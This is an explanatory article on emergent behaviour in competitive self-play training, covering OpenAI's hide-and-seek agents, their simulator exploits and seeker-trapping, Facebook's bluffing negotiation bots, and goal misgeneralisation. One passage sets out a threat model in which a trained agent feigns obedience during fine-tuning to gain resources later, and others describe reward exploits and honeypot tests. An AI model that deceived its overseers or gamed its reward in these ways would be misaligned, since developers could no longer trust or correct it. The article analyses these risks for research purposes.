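# Emergent behaviour in self-play agents: whether competitive training can produce goals nobody specified

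## How self-play works and the two readings of what it produces

Self-play is a way of training a computer program at a game, or at any task with opponents, by making it compete against copies or earlier versions of itself. TD-Gammon, the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon, learned this way in the 1990s, and DeepMind later built AlphaGo and AlphaZero, its programs for Go and other board games, around the same idea. The builders specify the rules of the game and a score for winning and losing, but the strategies arise in training, and some of them have surprised the builders. Researchers call behaviour emergent when it appears in training even though the scoring rule does not name it. They agree that this happens, but disagree about whether competition pushes skill upward without limit and whether it can leave a program pursuing goals that nobody chose for it.

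### Learning from reward

Self-play builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the standard loop in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. At every time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. In most recent systems, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The designers specify the goal by writing the reward function, the rule that scores what happens, which can be as short as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

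Training nudges the network's parameters so that actions which tend to precede high reward grow more probable. The quantity that these nudges push up is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a win a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a win now. Nothing in the sum mentions how the agent should earn its reward. Training strengthens any behaviour that reward tends to follow, whether or not the designers had it in mind. The reward function is also a tool of training only. Once training ends, what remains is a policy that used to score well, and the score itself may play no part in what the policy does next.

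### An opponent that learns

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to explain why an opponent matters. A single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it by trial and error, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way of black's expansion and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Go is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so whatever white learns makes the game harder for black.

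An agent training against a fixed opponent could find the best reply and stop improving, and it would learn little from an opponent that was far too strong. Training against a copy of itself avoids both problems. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of game-playing methods put to other uses, points out that the policy then always faces an opponent of comparable skill that improves as it does. The review also found that many researchers use "self-play" loosely, sometimes for single-player tasks in which a policy tries to beat its own earlier result. Only the narrower sense, in which the opponents are copies or past versions of the agent, is relevant to competition.

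To the agent, the opponent is part of the environment, but unlike the board, it keeps changing, so a move that won early in training may lose later. Zhang and colleagues list this as an open problem for self-play because it makes learning unstable. Leibo and colleagues see it as the source of the new behaviour. They define a challenge as any change in how well a policy does compared with its alternatives. A curriculum is a sequence of challenges, and an autocurriculum is a sequence that learners generate for one another by adapting to each other.

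A cycle of adaptation in self-play might begin with player one using strategy A, against which all of player two's options earn the same. Player two's training therefore has no difference in reward to learn from. Then player one finds strategy B through training, which earns more against player two's current policy, and starts using it often. Player two's options now earn different amounts, so trial and error shifts its policy towards the best response to B, the one that earns the most against it. Once player two has learned this response, B earns less than before, and player one has to adapt in turn. For example, in the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), hiders built forts out of boxes, seekers learned to get in using ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away beforehand.

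Neither player needed a reward for trying new things. Each only tried to raise its own score, but the other's learning kept changing which strategies scored well. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation" and see it as a way out of local optima, the mediocre solutions that a learner cannot leave because every small change makes things worse. In self-play, the two players are versions of one policy from different points in training, so the agent learns to exploit its own mistakes and then has to correct them.

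An agent can beat each previous version of itself without getting better in any lasting sense. If each new version in rock-paper-scissors trains only against the one before it, a policy that always plays rock gives way to one that always plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Designers therefore usually keep old versions and draw opponents from them. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, played its latest version 80 per cent of the time and otherwise a past version, with stronger ones chosen more often. A more elaborate method computes the best mixture of all the strategies found so far and trains the next policy against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, this method settles on playing each option a third of the time. It stops there because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

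An autocurriculum can cycle or settle. Leibo and colleagues expect it to settle in games with few strategies. They write that self-play does seem able to keep producing new ideas in games as large as Go or chess. That observation is based on the games people have tried, so it may not hold for others.

### Beyond what anybody specified

People who say that self-play went "beyond what was specified" may mean an unforeseen strategy, an exploit or a learned goal. These are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for another.

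An unforeseen strategy earns the reward in a way the designers did not think of. AlphaZero, for example, gives up chess pieces for a better position in ways that surprise human players. Its training rewarded wins, and it learned to win. The only failure was that the designers did not foresee how it would win, and a researcher can confirm this by asking them what they expected.

An exploit earns reward through a flaw in the environment or the scoring. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy trained with human raters to grab a ball with a claw. The policy instead learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The scoring rewarded this behaviour even though the designers wanted something else. If the designers fix the scoring and train the policy again, the trick should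 stop earning reward.

A learned goal is what a trained agent pursues, as shown by what it does when that goal no longer matches the reward. In a standard example, an agent learned to collect keys for opening boxes, then kept collecting keys it didn't need in a new version of its world with more keys than boxes. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the reward only during training. Inspecting the reward function would not have revealed the agent's goal, and neither would watching it in its original environment, where collecting keys was a good strategy.

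The claw and keys examples did not involve self-play. Exploits and misplaced goals can arise whenever an agent learns from reward, so anyone arguing against competition in particular has to show that it makes them more likely or worse.

An instrumental subgoal, which is easily confused with a learned goal, is something an agent pursues only because it helps to earn the reward. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which means that even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in working order. An agent that hoards supplies in order to win may likewise be pursuing only a subgoal. As long as hoarding helps, a subgoal and a learned goal look the same, so the test is to remove the advantage of hoarding. If the agent then stops, hoarding was a subgoal, but if it keeps hoarding at the expense of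 reward, skilfully and across many situations, hoarding has become a learned goal.

Ngo and colleagues require more than behaviour to say that a network has a goal in the full sense. The network must represent outcomes in its environment and predictions of which actions lead to them, and it must consistently use both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about a favoured set of outcomes. They called it an open question how far the networks of 2022 did this. The behavioural test is weaker, but researchers can run it without understanding how the network works internally.

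### The pessimistic and the optimistic reading

On the pessimistic reading, competition creates pressures that nobody specified, and these may drive skill without limit and instil dangerous goals. A fixed task limits how skilled an agent can become, but a learning opponent removes that limit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what may go wrong when many AI systems interact, warns that autocurricula could "run rampant" once such systems are deployed. The process could be open-ended, producing new and more capable behaviour without levelling off, and the report adds that it would then be fundamentally unpredictable. Even in a small environment, designers may not know what to guard against. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's account of its hide-and-seek work, acknowledges that the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

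*Multi-agent safety*, an essay about training general AI in simulated worlds full of rival agents, extends the worry to goals. Suppose the agents are rewarded for gathering virtual food. To gather more than their rivals, they might work out the physics of their world, invent means of communication or form coalitions, none of which the reward mentions. The essay suggests that amassing resources and building coalitions would help in nearly every situation, and that training would reinforce these habits so often that they became motives in their own right. Later, the developers give the agent a little extra training for a real job, such as running a company, in which it should not hoard resources. The agent could lose the old motive, or it could keep it and infer that pretending to obey now is the best way to get resources later. The essay considers the pretence more likely because it leaves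 the long-reinforced motive unchanged.

The argument about instrumental subgoals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized concerns what would serve a goal an agent already has. The essay is about how an agent acquires its goals in the first place. Its weak point is the claim that a little extra training cannot dislodge a motive, which it supports with an analogy to the robustness of human drives but no experiment.

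On the optimistic reading, emergent behaviour follows from designed incentives, so the environment limits it and designers can change it by changing those incentives. A designed incentive here is any feature of the reward, rules or environment, intended or not, that makes a behaviour advantageous. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that knowledge, perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities all serve the maximisation of reward, without needing a separate objective for each. This is the reading's most general premise, though the paper is about intelligence, not safety. If they are right, coalitions formed in the food world because they brought food, and changing what brings food would lead training to produce different behaviour.

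*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also makes the practical case for this reading. Because an agent's behaviour reflects the incentives of its training environments, designers can reward cooperation, order the environments to build up cooperative skill, and adjust how much the agents compete or hide from one another. They can also plant "honeypots", tests in which an agent seems to be unobserved and has a chance to cheat the others. In self-play, the designers also choose which past versions the agent plays against and when training stops.

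Stated that broadly, however, the optimistic premise is close to true by definition. Training reinforces rewarded behaviour, so nearly everything a trained agent does must once have been rewarded, or have accompanied something that was. A pessimist can accept this and still doubt that designers can work out the incentives in advance, when so many of them come from other learners, or that a policy will keep tracking those incentives after training ends. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis helps little with the second doubt, because it explains why abilities arise but not what a policy will use them for once the reward is gone.

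The dispute involves two independent questions, whether skill keeps growing and whether new goals form. A Go program might improve forever and still only try to win at Go, and someone could expect the same of self-play in general. New goals might also form without lasting growth in skill, since the key collector learned the wrong goal in a small and simple world. Someone could therefore expect most autocurricula to stall or go in circles and still worry about the goals their agents learn.

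The two can still interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly distinguishes capabilities (roughly, what an agent can do) from dispositions (what it is inclined to do), and notes that an agent might become deceptive only after it has learned to deceive reliably. Greater skill would make a bad goal more dangerous, but it would not explain where the goal came from. According to the same report, it remains largely unknown whether agents rewarded for beating others are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for doing well in absolute terms.

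"Pessimistic" and "optimistic" describe tendencies in how people interpret results, not organised schools, and the same work can lean both ways. The warning about autocurricula running rampant and the advice on designing better environments appear within a few pages of each other. *Multi-agent safety* raises doubts about the reward function, yet ends by proposing a designed incentive, in which developers place human instructions inside the simulated world and reward agents heavily for obeying them, especially where the instructions conflict with the agents' existing motives.

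## Hide-and-seek: six strategies from a reward for seeing and hiding

In 2019, OpenAI trained hide-and-seek agents in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps. The reward depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders, not on what anyone did with the objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents still learned to build forts, climb into them and ride around on boxes. Optimists can point out that these strategies followed closely from the rules of the arena, while pessimists can reply that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee all of them.

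### The game

Baker and colleagues built the arena in MuJoCo, a program that simulates physics. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps (40 per cent), the seekers cannot move and nobody earns reward. The hiders can use this preparation phase to run away or rearrange the arena.

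On each of the other 144 steps, the hiders get 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite, so the game is zero-sum between the teams. Teammates share the same reward for seeing or hiding. The only other term in the reward function is a penalty of −10 for an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square.

The agents are spheres that can push themselves along the floor, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent receives the position and velocity of whatever is in view within a 135-degree cone in front of it, and readings from 30 distance sensors, rather than pictures of the arena. Hiders and seekers use the same policy, and the observation includes which team each agent belongs to.

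By 2019, self-play programs had already beaten professionals at Go and Dota 2, and some researchers doubted that hide-and-seek added much. "I see no groundbreaking methods here", Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, said in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Baker and his co-authors did use standard methods, but they considered it new that agents learned to use tools in a physical setting without any reward for using them. Earlier experiments had explicitly rewarded agents for handling tools. The network was small, with 1.6 million parameters, and it started from random values, so it had no prior information about what a box or a ramp is good for.

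### From running away to riding boxes

The seekers first learned to chase and the hiders to run. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts during the preparation phase, pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to keep the seekers out. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump inside. Within about 10 million more games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

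Baker and colleagues believed this fourth stage would be the last, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. The next strategy, which the researchers called box surfing, appeared only after about 380 million games in total, some 270 million after ramp defence. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, which they could still climb, then step from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort.

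Surfing was possible because agents in the simulation move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are on the ground. Unlike a person standing on a crate, an agent on top of a box can move both itself and the box by grabbing the box and pushing itself forward.

The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Quanta Magazine reports that this sixth stage emerged after 458 million games. The defence was only partly effective, and the hiders' reward kept falling after they learned it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Larger teams locked more boxes by dividing the work. Two hiders locked 25 per cent more than a single hider, and three locked 36 per cent more.

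The falling reward also shows why these stages can't be identified from reward alone. When both sides improve, either side's reward may rise, fall or stay flat. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many objects they locked, averaging the figures over three training runs. When hiders began building forts, for example, the number of boxes they moved and locked during the preparation phase jumped.

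According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted that agents would chase, hide and build forts, and none of the first four strategies surprised them. But Baker told the magazine of box surfing, "We were not expecting that to happen". Box surfing was also an exploit, because it relied on a rule that the designers had written without considering what an agent on top of a box could do with it.

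### What a locked ramp is worth

Although the reward function doesn't mention ramps, it can account for the whole value of locking one. Let *p* be the chance that all the hiders are out of sight on a given scored step. The hiders' expected reward for that step is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

and for the whole game it is 144 × (2*p* − 1), as long as nobody leaves the area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seekers who know how to use ramps find the hiders half the time. Then *p* is 0.5 and the hiders expect 0. If locking the ramps raises *p* to 0.8, they expect 144 × 0.6 = 86.4, and the seekers' expectation falls from 0 to −86.4.

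The gain falls from 86.4 to about 62 when discounted to the first step of the game, using Baker and colleagues' discount factor of 0.998. Nobody scores during the preparation phase, so the hiders lose no reward by dragging the ramps away then, only time they could have spent on something else.

All of the gain comes from staying hidden, which is what the designers specified. Locking a ramp is therefore an instrumental subgoal.

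The same calculation explains why ramp defence appeared when it did. Before the seekers could climb, a fort might have kept the hiders out of sight on 80 per cent of the steps with or without loose ramps nearby, so locking the ramps would have added nothing to the hiders' reward. Once the seekers learned to climb, locking the ramps became worth 86.4. Its value depended on what the seekers had learned, so a designer could not have worked it out from the reward function alone.

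The published experiments do not show whether locking ramps also became a learned goal, because locking was useful throughout the game in which the hiders learned it.

### How much depended on the arena

If the optimistic reading is right, changing the arena should change the behaviour. Baker and colleagues tested this by gradually removing variety from the game while keeping the batch size (the amount of experience used for each network update) constant.

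| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

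The researchers conclude that randomness helps new strategies emerge. In these results, the walls seem to matter most. With random walls, even a single hider and a single seeker with seven boxes of fixed shape went through all six stages. Without walls, teams of up to three went through only four stages, and single players only two. In two of the settings without walls, the hiders never built a proper fort, but ran away and carried boxes as movable shields. Walls may help because a hider in a corner needs fewer boxes to close itself in, which makes a first successful fort easier to find by accident.

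Changing a rule could also change the form a strategy took. The quadrant environment, a simpler version of the game, has one fixed room with one or two doors, plus two boxes and a single ramp. The agents went through running, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence there too. But since no agent could lock the ramp, the hiders defended themselves by pulling it into the room before blocking the doors with boxes.

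These results support the optimistic reading fairly directly. The competition and the reward for hiding stayed much the same, yet the number of strategies fell from six to two when the agents had less to use in the arena. Some of the missing strategies might still have appeared in the plainer arenas with more training or a larger batch.

Other failures came more from the training method than from the arena. With the default batch of 64,000 short chunks of experience, the agents needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence reliably enough to count. With half that batch size, they needed only slightly more games. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it within the number of games OpenAI allotted.

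Progress also depended on a second network, the value function, which predicts future reward during training and is not used to choose actions afterwards. Baker and colleagues gave it access to the full state of the arena, including objects and other agents that an individual agent could not see. When they restricted it to what each agent could observe, training with the same amount of computation did not get past the third stage.

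These stalls give an optimist some evidence that competition does not drive skill upward by itself, but it is weaker than the evidence from the missing walls. A plain arena may offer nothing more to learn, while a small batch or a poor value function only makes learning harder, and more computing power or a better algorithm might overcome that.

### Skills that stayed in the game

Competition looks better when compared with training without opponents. Baker and colleagues trained agents to explore the arena by rewarding them for reaching states they had rarely visited. The agents kept moving boxes around when a "state" meant only the boxes' positions, but moved them much less when it also included rotation and velocity, or when it included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. The designers therefore had to choose which features of the world were worth exploring. They did not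 have to do this in hide-and-seek, because boxes and ramps became important as soon as an opponent could use them.

The researchers then asked whether skills learned through competition were useful elsewhere. They took agents trained in hide-and-seek, reset the final layer of their networks and tested them on five tasks without opponents. They compared these agents with others trained for exploration and others that started from scratch.

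The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on three of the five tests: finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point; locking four boxes in an order the agent had to discover; and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploration agents on a test of counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall.

The most telling result came from the remaining task, building a shelter around a cylinder, which closely resembles building a fort. Agents that had built forts in hide-and-seek reached the same final reward as agents starting from scratch, but took slightly longer. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents could clearly place objects precisely but could not use this skill in other contexts after a little extra training. The researchers attributed this to the network representing its skills in an entangled way, which made it hard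 for further training to reuse one skill separately.

Progress in the game also did not reliably improve performance on the tests. Sixth-stage policies did 20 per cent better than first-stage policies at locking a box and returning. On the building tasks, first-stage policies did about as well as later ones, even though they had not yet learned to use any tools. First-stage policies were best at counting hidden boxes, and further competition made them worse at it.

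Skill did carry over to small changes in the game. The hiders' reward declined only gradually when the researchers put four to six hiders in an arena instead of the usual one to three, or three or four ramps instead of two. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work like this trains agents for one particular niche or enables them to handle unfamiliar situations. The transfer results suggest the former, since after six rounds of strategy the agents were good at hide-and-seek but showed little sign of a more general ability.

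Baker and colleagues describe the game's strategy space as "inherently bounded" and write that it probably won't go beyond the six stages without changes. This is an important limit on the claim that competition can increase skill indefinitely, but it applies only to this game. They also suggest that self-play in sufficiently complex environments could lead to open-ended growth. Their forecast of no further stages deserves some caution too, since they had expected the sequence to end at four.

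### Flaws in the simulator

Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's announcement, lists three exploits besides box surfing. Some hiders removed the ramps from the play area by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch them upwards. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

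Endless running earned a high reward under the original scheme because a hider that runs far enough behind a box is out of sight. The designers wanted agents to compete inside the arena, so they added a penalty of −10 for leaving it, ten times the penalty for one step in view of a seeker. An optimist can fairly say that one designed incentive caused the behaviour and another discouraged it. But the repair depended on someone noticing the problem, which is easy when the agents are coloured figures in a small simulated room.

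Many exploits, like the claw held in front of the camera, arise without an opponent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers. The accounts cover many kinds of machine learning, but the paper describes models that learn from reward as exceptionally prone to breaking constraints that developers thought they had imposed. It attributes this mainly to objectives and constraints that capture human intentions imperfectly.

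Competition may still have affected when the agents found the flaw behind surfing. The seekers had little reason to try anything more complicated while they could use ramps to get into the forts. Once the hiders learned ramp defence, that route closed and climbing a box became worthwhile. If so, an opponent that blocks the ordinary ways of winning makes any remaining flaw more valuable, even one that nobody would otherwise have found. A fixed task might never have created that pressure. The order of the stages fits this explanation, but no experiment tested it in isolation.

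### Hiders that trapped the seekers

The best evidence for the pessimistic reading comes from variants of the game that Baker and colleagues describe in an appendix. They added food to the arena to see whether they could steer what the hiders built. In the first attempt, five food pellets lay near the centre, and hiders could earn extra reward by eating, but only while every hider was out of sight. As planned, the hiders learned to build their forts around the food.

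In a second variant, the pellet disappeared when a hider ate it and a new one appeared elsewhere within a central square, so the hiders needed a fort large enough to cover every place food might appear. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the whole area, the hiders learned to build one after about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ samples of experience. At a fifth, it took them about 4.5 × 10¹⁰. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Food was still worth the same, so the incentive alone did not guarantee the behaviour the designers had in mind. Either the eight boxes were too few for such a large fort, or training settled on the easier strategy and never found the better one.

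The third variant dropped the reward for hiding. Two seekers earned a reward of 3 for each food pellet they collected from the 50 scattered over the middle of the arena. Three hiders lost whatever the seekers gained, and they could use seven long boxes. Only the hiders could move during the first 100 of the 200 steps, and they could not move during the last 60. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

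After about 7 × 10¹⁰ samples, the hiders learned to trap the seekers during the preparation phase. Two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner. The third followed at a distance, waited for its teammates to get out of the way and then helped close off the corner with a box. The hiders even learned to use two boxes to make the trap secure. Baker and his co-authors write that this behaviour was "completely surprising to us".

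Immobilising the seekers was also very good play, because the hiders would lose nothing if the seekers never left the corner, compared with 150 points if they ate everything. The scoring had no flaw for the hiders to exploit, and they showed no sign of a goal beyond the one in the reward function. Keeping the seekers in the corner was an instrumental subgoal that served the specified reward better than the plan the researchers had imagined.

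The designers had included a penalty of −1 for hiders that came too close to the walls, to keep them near the food. At first it applied only after the preparation phase, by which time the hiders could already have finished the trap and left the corner. The researchers also tried the game without the penalty and with it applied throughout.

With no penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers twice as fast, after about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ samples, and one hider stayed in the corner with them. With the penalty in force throughout, learning took about 14 × 10¹⁰ samples. The hiders then stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers towards the corner from a distance.

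The reward concerned food, yet the hiders learned to restrain their opponents under every version of the penalty. When one method incurred a heavy penalty, they found another. The designers' change affected only how long this took and how the hiders did it. A pessimist could conclude that, in a system with more at stake than virtual food, developers could mistake that kind of delay for a solution.

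The variants were nevertheless a weak test of whether redesign works. In every variant, the seekers still could not move for half the game and the hiders could push them around, which made trapping possible. Fixing the seekers to the floor during the preparation phase would have prevented the hiders from pushing them into a corner. The penalty was meant to keep hiders near the food, and no version of it applied to moving a seeker. The results therefore show that designers can misjudge which incentive matters, but not that the behaviour would survive the removal of the right one.

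The experiments support the optimists' explanation of where the strategies came from better than they support the optimists' confidence in redesign. Walls, movable boxes, a rule about forces and a team of motionless opponents can explain the behaviour without any new goal. But even in a game simple enough to describe on a page, Baker and his colleagues identified several of the incentives these created only after agents had found them.

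### Later versions of the game

Other researchers have repeated part of the result. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) presented a system for spreading training over many computers and used it to run hide-and-seek with the environment, policy model and training settings of the 2019 experiment. Their agents reached the fourth stage up to five times faster than the original agents. None of the existing open-source systems they tried could handle training at the necessary scale. When the playground was doubled in size, agents needed almost twice as long with the same computing resources, and using more than 15,000 processor cores roughly halved that time.

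This is good evidence that the first four stages didn't result from quirks in OpenAI's software. But the published description of the run ends with ramp locking, so it doesn't confirm box surfing, the strategy that surprised the original researchers.

Chen, Xu and their co-authors reached the four stages of the quadrant environment with half as much experience as ordinary self-play needs. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) explains the idea with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player earns a reward only by winning *n* rounds in a row. If both players choose at random, the chance of this is 1 in 3ⁿ, or 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds, so an agent that always starts from the first round gets almost no rewards to learn from. If some games start at the last round, the agent can learn that round first and then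 work backwards, and the experience it needs grows in proportion to *n* instead of 3ⁿ.

A fort poses a similar problem, because a few boxes in the wrong places do little to hide anyone. The new method therefore restarts games from situations where the agents seem to have the most to learn, for example with the hiders already close to a box. The opponents still create the pressure to build, but the starting positions affect how soon the agents respond to it, so designers can influence the agents through these positions as well as the reward. Yi Wu, a member of the 2019 team, co-authored both this work and the large-scale replication, so neither was fully independent.

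Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) got a different result in a smaller replication, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They let the agents fly, replaced the ramps with windows and doorways, and trained the hiders on four levels of increasing difficulty. They report chasing and fort building. In a comparison over 3.3 million steps without the levels, the hiders only ran away.

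Their forts are weaker evidence of emergence than the 2019 forts, because the design included a reward for closing a door or window. They also claim that their hiders learned to build shelters faster, after 2.3 million steps compared with 25 million. But the 25 million in the original experiment were games of 240 steps each, so the two numbers measure different things.

The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), uses foundation models as players. These are large networks already trained on data from the web. They see the arena through first-person images, act by writing short Python programs and record what they have learned in a playbook of skill files, which they consult in the next round. They quickly learn to use tools effectively, without the long random trial and error that the 2019 agents went through. However, they begin with abstract knowledge of objects, tools and geometry,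 so their success is weaker evidence of what competition can produce from scratch.

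## Negotiating bots and fruit gatherers: bluffing and aggression that no reward named

Two years before OpenAI published its hide-and-seek work, newspapers reported that AI agents had learned to lie and to attack each other. The agents that lied were Facebook chatbots negotiating in English, and the agents that attacked were gathering apples in a simple video game at DeepMind. In both experiments, the reward depended only on what an agent ended up with, either points from a deal or apples from the field. Neither reward function included a term for false statements or attacks.

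### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents divide a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. The full set is worth 10 points to each agent, but each has its own values for the items and can't see the other's. The agents exchange messages, then separately state the division they agreed on. Both score 0 if their statements conflict or if they end without a deal after ten turns. The game isn't zero-sum, because an item may be worth much more to one agent than to the other, but they can't both score 10.

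Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to predict what a person would write next, using 5,808 human negotiations they had collected on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. This imitation model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an agent that started as the imitation model and negotiated against a frozen copy of it. After each conversation, training made the agent's words more probable if its score was above its running average and less probable if it was below. The researchers called this self-play because the opponent was an earlier version of the agent, but that opponent never learned, so it couldn't generate an autocurriculum.

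Agents could also plan ahead during a conversation. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the rest of the negotiation might go after each one, and sent the message with the highest expected score. The table gives each system's average score first and its partner's second, with failed negotiations counting as 0.

| System | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
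|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

Much of what the agent learned from reinforcement learning was how to beat one particular partner, the imitation model. It did much better against that model but slightly worse against people. Agents that were trained for reward, or that planned for it, tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

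The system that used both methods produced the bluff that attracted attention. In one conversation, it negotiated with a person over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the other items were worth nothing to it. It first offered the ball in return for everything else, which meant asking for four books it didn't value and could later concede. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

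Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this and write that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They add that deceit requires forming a hypothesis about what the other side believes. The experiment does not show that the agents formed such hypotheses, because training or planning would favour any message that led to a higher score. Alex Rudnicky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point in Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate*, where he found the result interesting because a bot could work through complex human behaviour without truly understanding it.

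### Where the bluff came from

The agents had learned from thousands of people haggling before they earned any reward, so they may have copied their bluffing. Slashdot's *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie* quotes a Quartz report that Facebook wasn't sure whether the system had learned the tactic from people or found it by accident.

Lewis and colleagues favour the reward as the explanation for the deception. They write that people in the dataset were generally honest, so the imitation model would give a deceptive message a low probability even if it might score well. Planning can choose such a message because it ranks drafts by expected score instead of by how human they sound.

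However, the agent drafts those messages by sampling from a network that learned to write from people. When two imitation models negotiated with each other, 76 per cent of their messages appeared word for word in the human data. The people also had a reason to bluff, since they earned a bonus for a maximum score. Facebook described feigned interest as a tactic that people use regularly, but stressed that nobody had programmed it. The person in the conversation about the hats was not entirely candid either, objecting that the ball would give them nothing although it was worth 2 points to them.

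Planning may have contributed more to the bluff than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning multiplied the credit a word received by 0.95 for each word that separated it from the end of the conversation. An opening demand 40 words before the end therefore received 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, of the credit given to the final word. Planning applied no such discount, so it could favour an opening bluff based on its full expected benefit.

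The most likely explanation is that the agent learned the sentences from people and that training for reward made it choose them more often. Researchers could test this by running all four systems through the same set of negotiations and counting how often each feigned interest. If the imitation model bluffed as often as the others, training for reward would not have increased bluffing. Lewis and colleagues did not publish such a count, so the study is weak evidence that deception originates in self-play.

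### A private shorthand and a supposed shutdown

The researchers had frozen the opponent because, when both agents kept learning, their messages drifted away from English. Fortune (2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to human shorthand in an explanation quoted by Gizmodo. Saying "the" five times, for instance, could mean that the speaker wanted five copies of an item.

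The reward can explain the drift. Points depended on the deal, so a message in code worked as well as one in English if the partner responded correctly. Two agents that learn together can adjust to each other's code, but a frozen model of human dialogue can't learn a new one. Lewis and colleagues also gave the learning agent one round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning, to keep its language close to the human examples.

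OpenAI had a similar problem with agents that developed a language from scratch. When the agents had a large vocabulary, they packed whole sentences into single symbols. OpenAI discouraged this by adding a reward for using words that were already popular.

The reports of a shutdown appeared more than six weeks after Facebook published its study. The Telegraph's headline read "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian broadcaster Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) records that the Mirror declared robot intelligence dangerous.

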